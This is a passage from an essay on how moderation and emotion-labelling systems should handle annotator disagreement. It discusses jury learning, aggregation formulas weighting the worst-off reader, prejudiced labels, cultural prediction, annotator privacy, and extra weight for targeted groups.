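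The decision rule matters as well. A comment counted as toxic if its average rating was at least 1. If three of 12 jurors rate a comment 4 and the other nine rate it 0, the average is exactly 1, so three people with strong views can outweigh nine, whereas a majority vote would have left the comment up.

### How much should the unhappiest reader count?

Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas that make this choice explicit. If j_i is how good an outcome is for juror i, the value of the outcome for the whole jury is

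w_α = [(1/n) Σ j_i^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

A higher α gives more weight to the people who do worst. At α = 0, the formula is an ordinary average. At α = 1, the formula would divide by zero, so its limit, the geometric mean, takes its place. As α approaches infinity, the result approaches the lowest individual score.

Suppose leaving the goat message up is worth 10 to each of the six people who find it affectionate and 2 to each of the four who find it insulting, while hiding it is worth 5 to each person.

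| α | Leave it up | Hide it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 | 5 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 5 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 5 |
| No limit | 2 | 5 |

The system should leave the message up if α is 0 or 1 and hide it if α is 2 or more. People's readings are the same in both cases, and more annotation would not reveal the right α. The formula also assumes that one person's 2 means the same as another's, which is doubtful for feelings. Still, a platform that uses a plain average is using an α of 0, even if it did not choose that value deliberately.

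### Should prejudiced readings count?

One objection to preserving every reading is that some are prejudiced. Frenda and colleagues describe the shared aim of perspectivist work as "giving the same weight to all voices". But some people see nothing wrong with a slur because they despise its targets, and it's hard to see why a moderation system should give their reading equal weight.

This matters because readers disagree most about this kind of text. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) found that majority ratings differed more between regions for comments mentioning a religion, gender or sexual orientation than for other comments. For example, regions split four to four on a comment complaining about transgender students and athletes, though each region's rating may come from as few as three people.

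Keeping a prejudiced label in a dataset doesn't oblige anyone to act on it, and researchers studying prejudice need such labels. Majority voting doesn't remove prejudice that is common among annotators. Jury learning lets a developer leave people out, but Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who selects racist jurors, on purpose or by accident, will get a racist model. Choosing jurors by race or gender doesn't prevent this, because people in any group can be prejudiced.

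The objection seems right about how a system should act, though not about how data should be collected. The labels show that people disagree but not which of them are prejudiced, so a platform needs a separate standard, such as a rule against attacks on people's religion. Sorensen and colleagues face the same difficulty in deciding which answers are reasonable.

### A shared rule needs one answer

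A message in a group chat is either visible or hidden. The system could hide the goat message only from members in country B, but those members would then see replies to a message they couldn't read. A rule that changes with the reader is also hard for senders to follow.

A system that must produce a single outcome doesn't need a single reading at every earlier stage. A jury combines many predicted readings into one verdict, and the platform can use close votes to identify messages a person should check. Different communities can also have different rules. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) treats this as a form of steering, in which a model faithfully adopts the policy of whichever organisation is using it. In one domain, models that followed a policy's reasoning to very different degrees reached similar accuracy, so correct decisions alone didn't show whose values a model was applying.

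Borderline cases remain hard even when a model preserves disagreement. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. Models trained on majority labels and on soft labels were both about 80% accurate on posts where annotators agreed and about 58% accurate on disputed ones. A per-annotator model had a gap of 28 points. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the "correct" label of a disputed post rests on a split vote. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the remedy is to change the annotation design. If a platform wants to enforce a boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts, it has to write that boundary down in prescriptive guidelines.

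Cultural differences in labels also shouldn't directly determine the rules. Davani and colleagues state that a group's tendency to call more or less content offensive doesn't necessarily mean that moderation policies should differ for that group, and that no culture's labels are more correct than another's. This caution seems well justified, because ratings show how people react, while policymakers also have to consider free expression, the harm a post may cause and whether users can predict how their messages will be treated.

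Gordon and colleagues also warn that a platform could blame the jury for an unpopular decision. They hold the platform responsible and recommend that it publish the jury's make-up.

### Predicting by culture, and keeping records of people

If a chatbot tells everyone in country B that the message is insulting, it ignores the differences among them. The 21-country study found that country and region explain little of the variation in how strict individuals are. Xu and Jurgens warn that predictions based on broad groups and little data may reproduce stereotypes, even when the aim is to represent a minority.

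Modelling individuals reduces this problem. In the jury study, the average error on individual ratings was 0.90 for the standard classifier, 0.81 with group information only and 0.61 with information about the annotator as well, so most of the improvement came from knowing the person. However, a new user has no past judgments to learn from. Ignoring their country would not make the system neutral, because its default answers would still reflect the people who labelled the training data. A reasonable compromise is to use culture only as a first guess, tell the user so ("many people in country B would find this rude"), and drop the guess once the user's own answers contradict it.

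But modelling individuals brings back the privacy risk of keeping long records of people's labels. A list of messages that someone found hurtful would also help anyone who wanted to upset them. Leaving out annotators' codes doesn't remove the risk. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) predicted the ratings in the same toxicity data from annotators' personal details and their answers to a survey about online content. Fewer than 9% of the distinct combinations of answers belonged to more than one annotator, so a full set of answers identified a person almost as well as a code would.

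They also found a partial remedy, which was to ask only three questions, about race, use of social media and whether toxic posts are a problem. With these answers, the error on individual ratings was 0.79, the same as with the full set of demographic details. It was 0.88 from the text alone and 0.69 with all the details and survey answers. An average of 31 annotators shared each combination of the three answers, but the numbers varied so much that some combinations must have had very few people.

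Gordon and colleagues suggest drawing on differential privacy, which limits how far any one person's data can change a model. That fits poorly with a model meant to learn what one person thinks. A personal filter could instead store the user's judgments on their phone and let them delete them. If a question comes up rarely, the system could ask the user directly and keep no record.

### When the message targets a minority

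Fleisig and colleagues argue that when a text may demean a group, the readings of that group's members deserve particular attention, because they are the people most affected and usually know most about the harm. The goat message could be a joke about age, and older people may notice something in it that others miss. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues point out that crowdworkers tend to be young, so older people are also easy to outvote.

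Fleisig and colleagues built a two-part system that predicts which group a text targets and how annotators from that group would rate it. Its error in predicting the group's average rating was 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a text-only model. They suggest using the system to find texts on which the targeted group probably disagrees with the majority, and sending these to human moderators.

It isn't accurate enough to do much more than that. On 100 hand-checked texts, the first part identified exactly the right groups 58% of the time and was at least partly right 81% of the time. When it is wrong, the second part bases its estimate on the wrong people. The error was also larger, at 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 4, for texts that the targeted group did find offensive, which are the ones that matter most.

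Giving extra weight to the judgments of the group a text targets also raises problems of principle. Members of a group disagree with each other, and some texts set two groups against each other, so both could claim the extra weight. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge both problems and warn against using predicted opinions as a substitute for recruiting more people from the group. The argument for extra weight is strongest when the question is whether a text hurts the people it is about, and weaker when the question is what the sender intended, because being the target of a remark doesn't make someone better informed about the sender's intent.

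### Is emotion different?

The case for keeping several readings is generally stronger for emotion than for offensiveness. A chatbot can say that the goat message sounds affectionate to some people and insulting to others without choosing between them. There is usually no rule to enforce, and an unusual reading of a poem or a painting harms nobody. Most of the objections about prejudice and shared rules are therefore much weaker for emotion, but those about stereotypes and privacy are not.

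The contrast fails when someone acts on the emotional reading. If an employer scores staff on how friendly their messages sound, a worker from country A could lose a bonus because the model labels teasing the way people in country B would. The employer is in effect enforcing a rule about emotion, and the worker needs to know whose reading the rule is based on. A moderation system may also depend on an emotional reading, because whether the goat message was affectionate partly determines whether it breaks a rule against insults.

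A judgment of offensiveness sometimes affects only one reader. For example, a personal filter can hide a joke from a recipient who dislikes jokes of that kind, whether or not anyone else finds it offensive. So in choosing whose reading to act on, whether the output affects other people matters more than whether the label is an emotion or a degree of offensiveness.

With emotion, it also matters whether the question is about the writer's emotion or the reader's. If the recipient wants to know whether the sender was angry, the sender is better placed to answer than any jury of annotators, but may not answer honestly.
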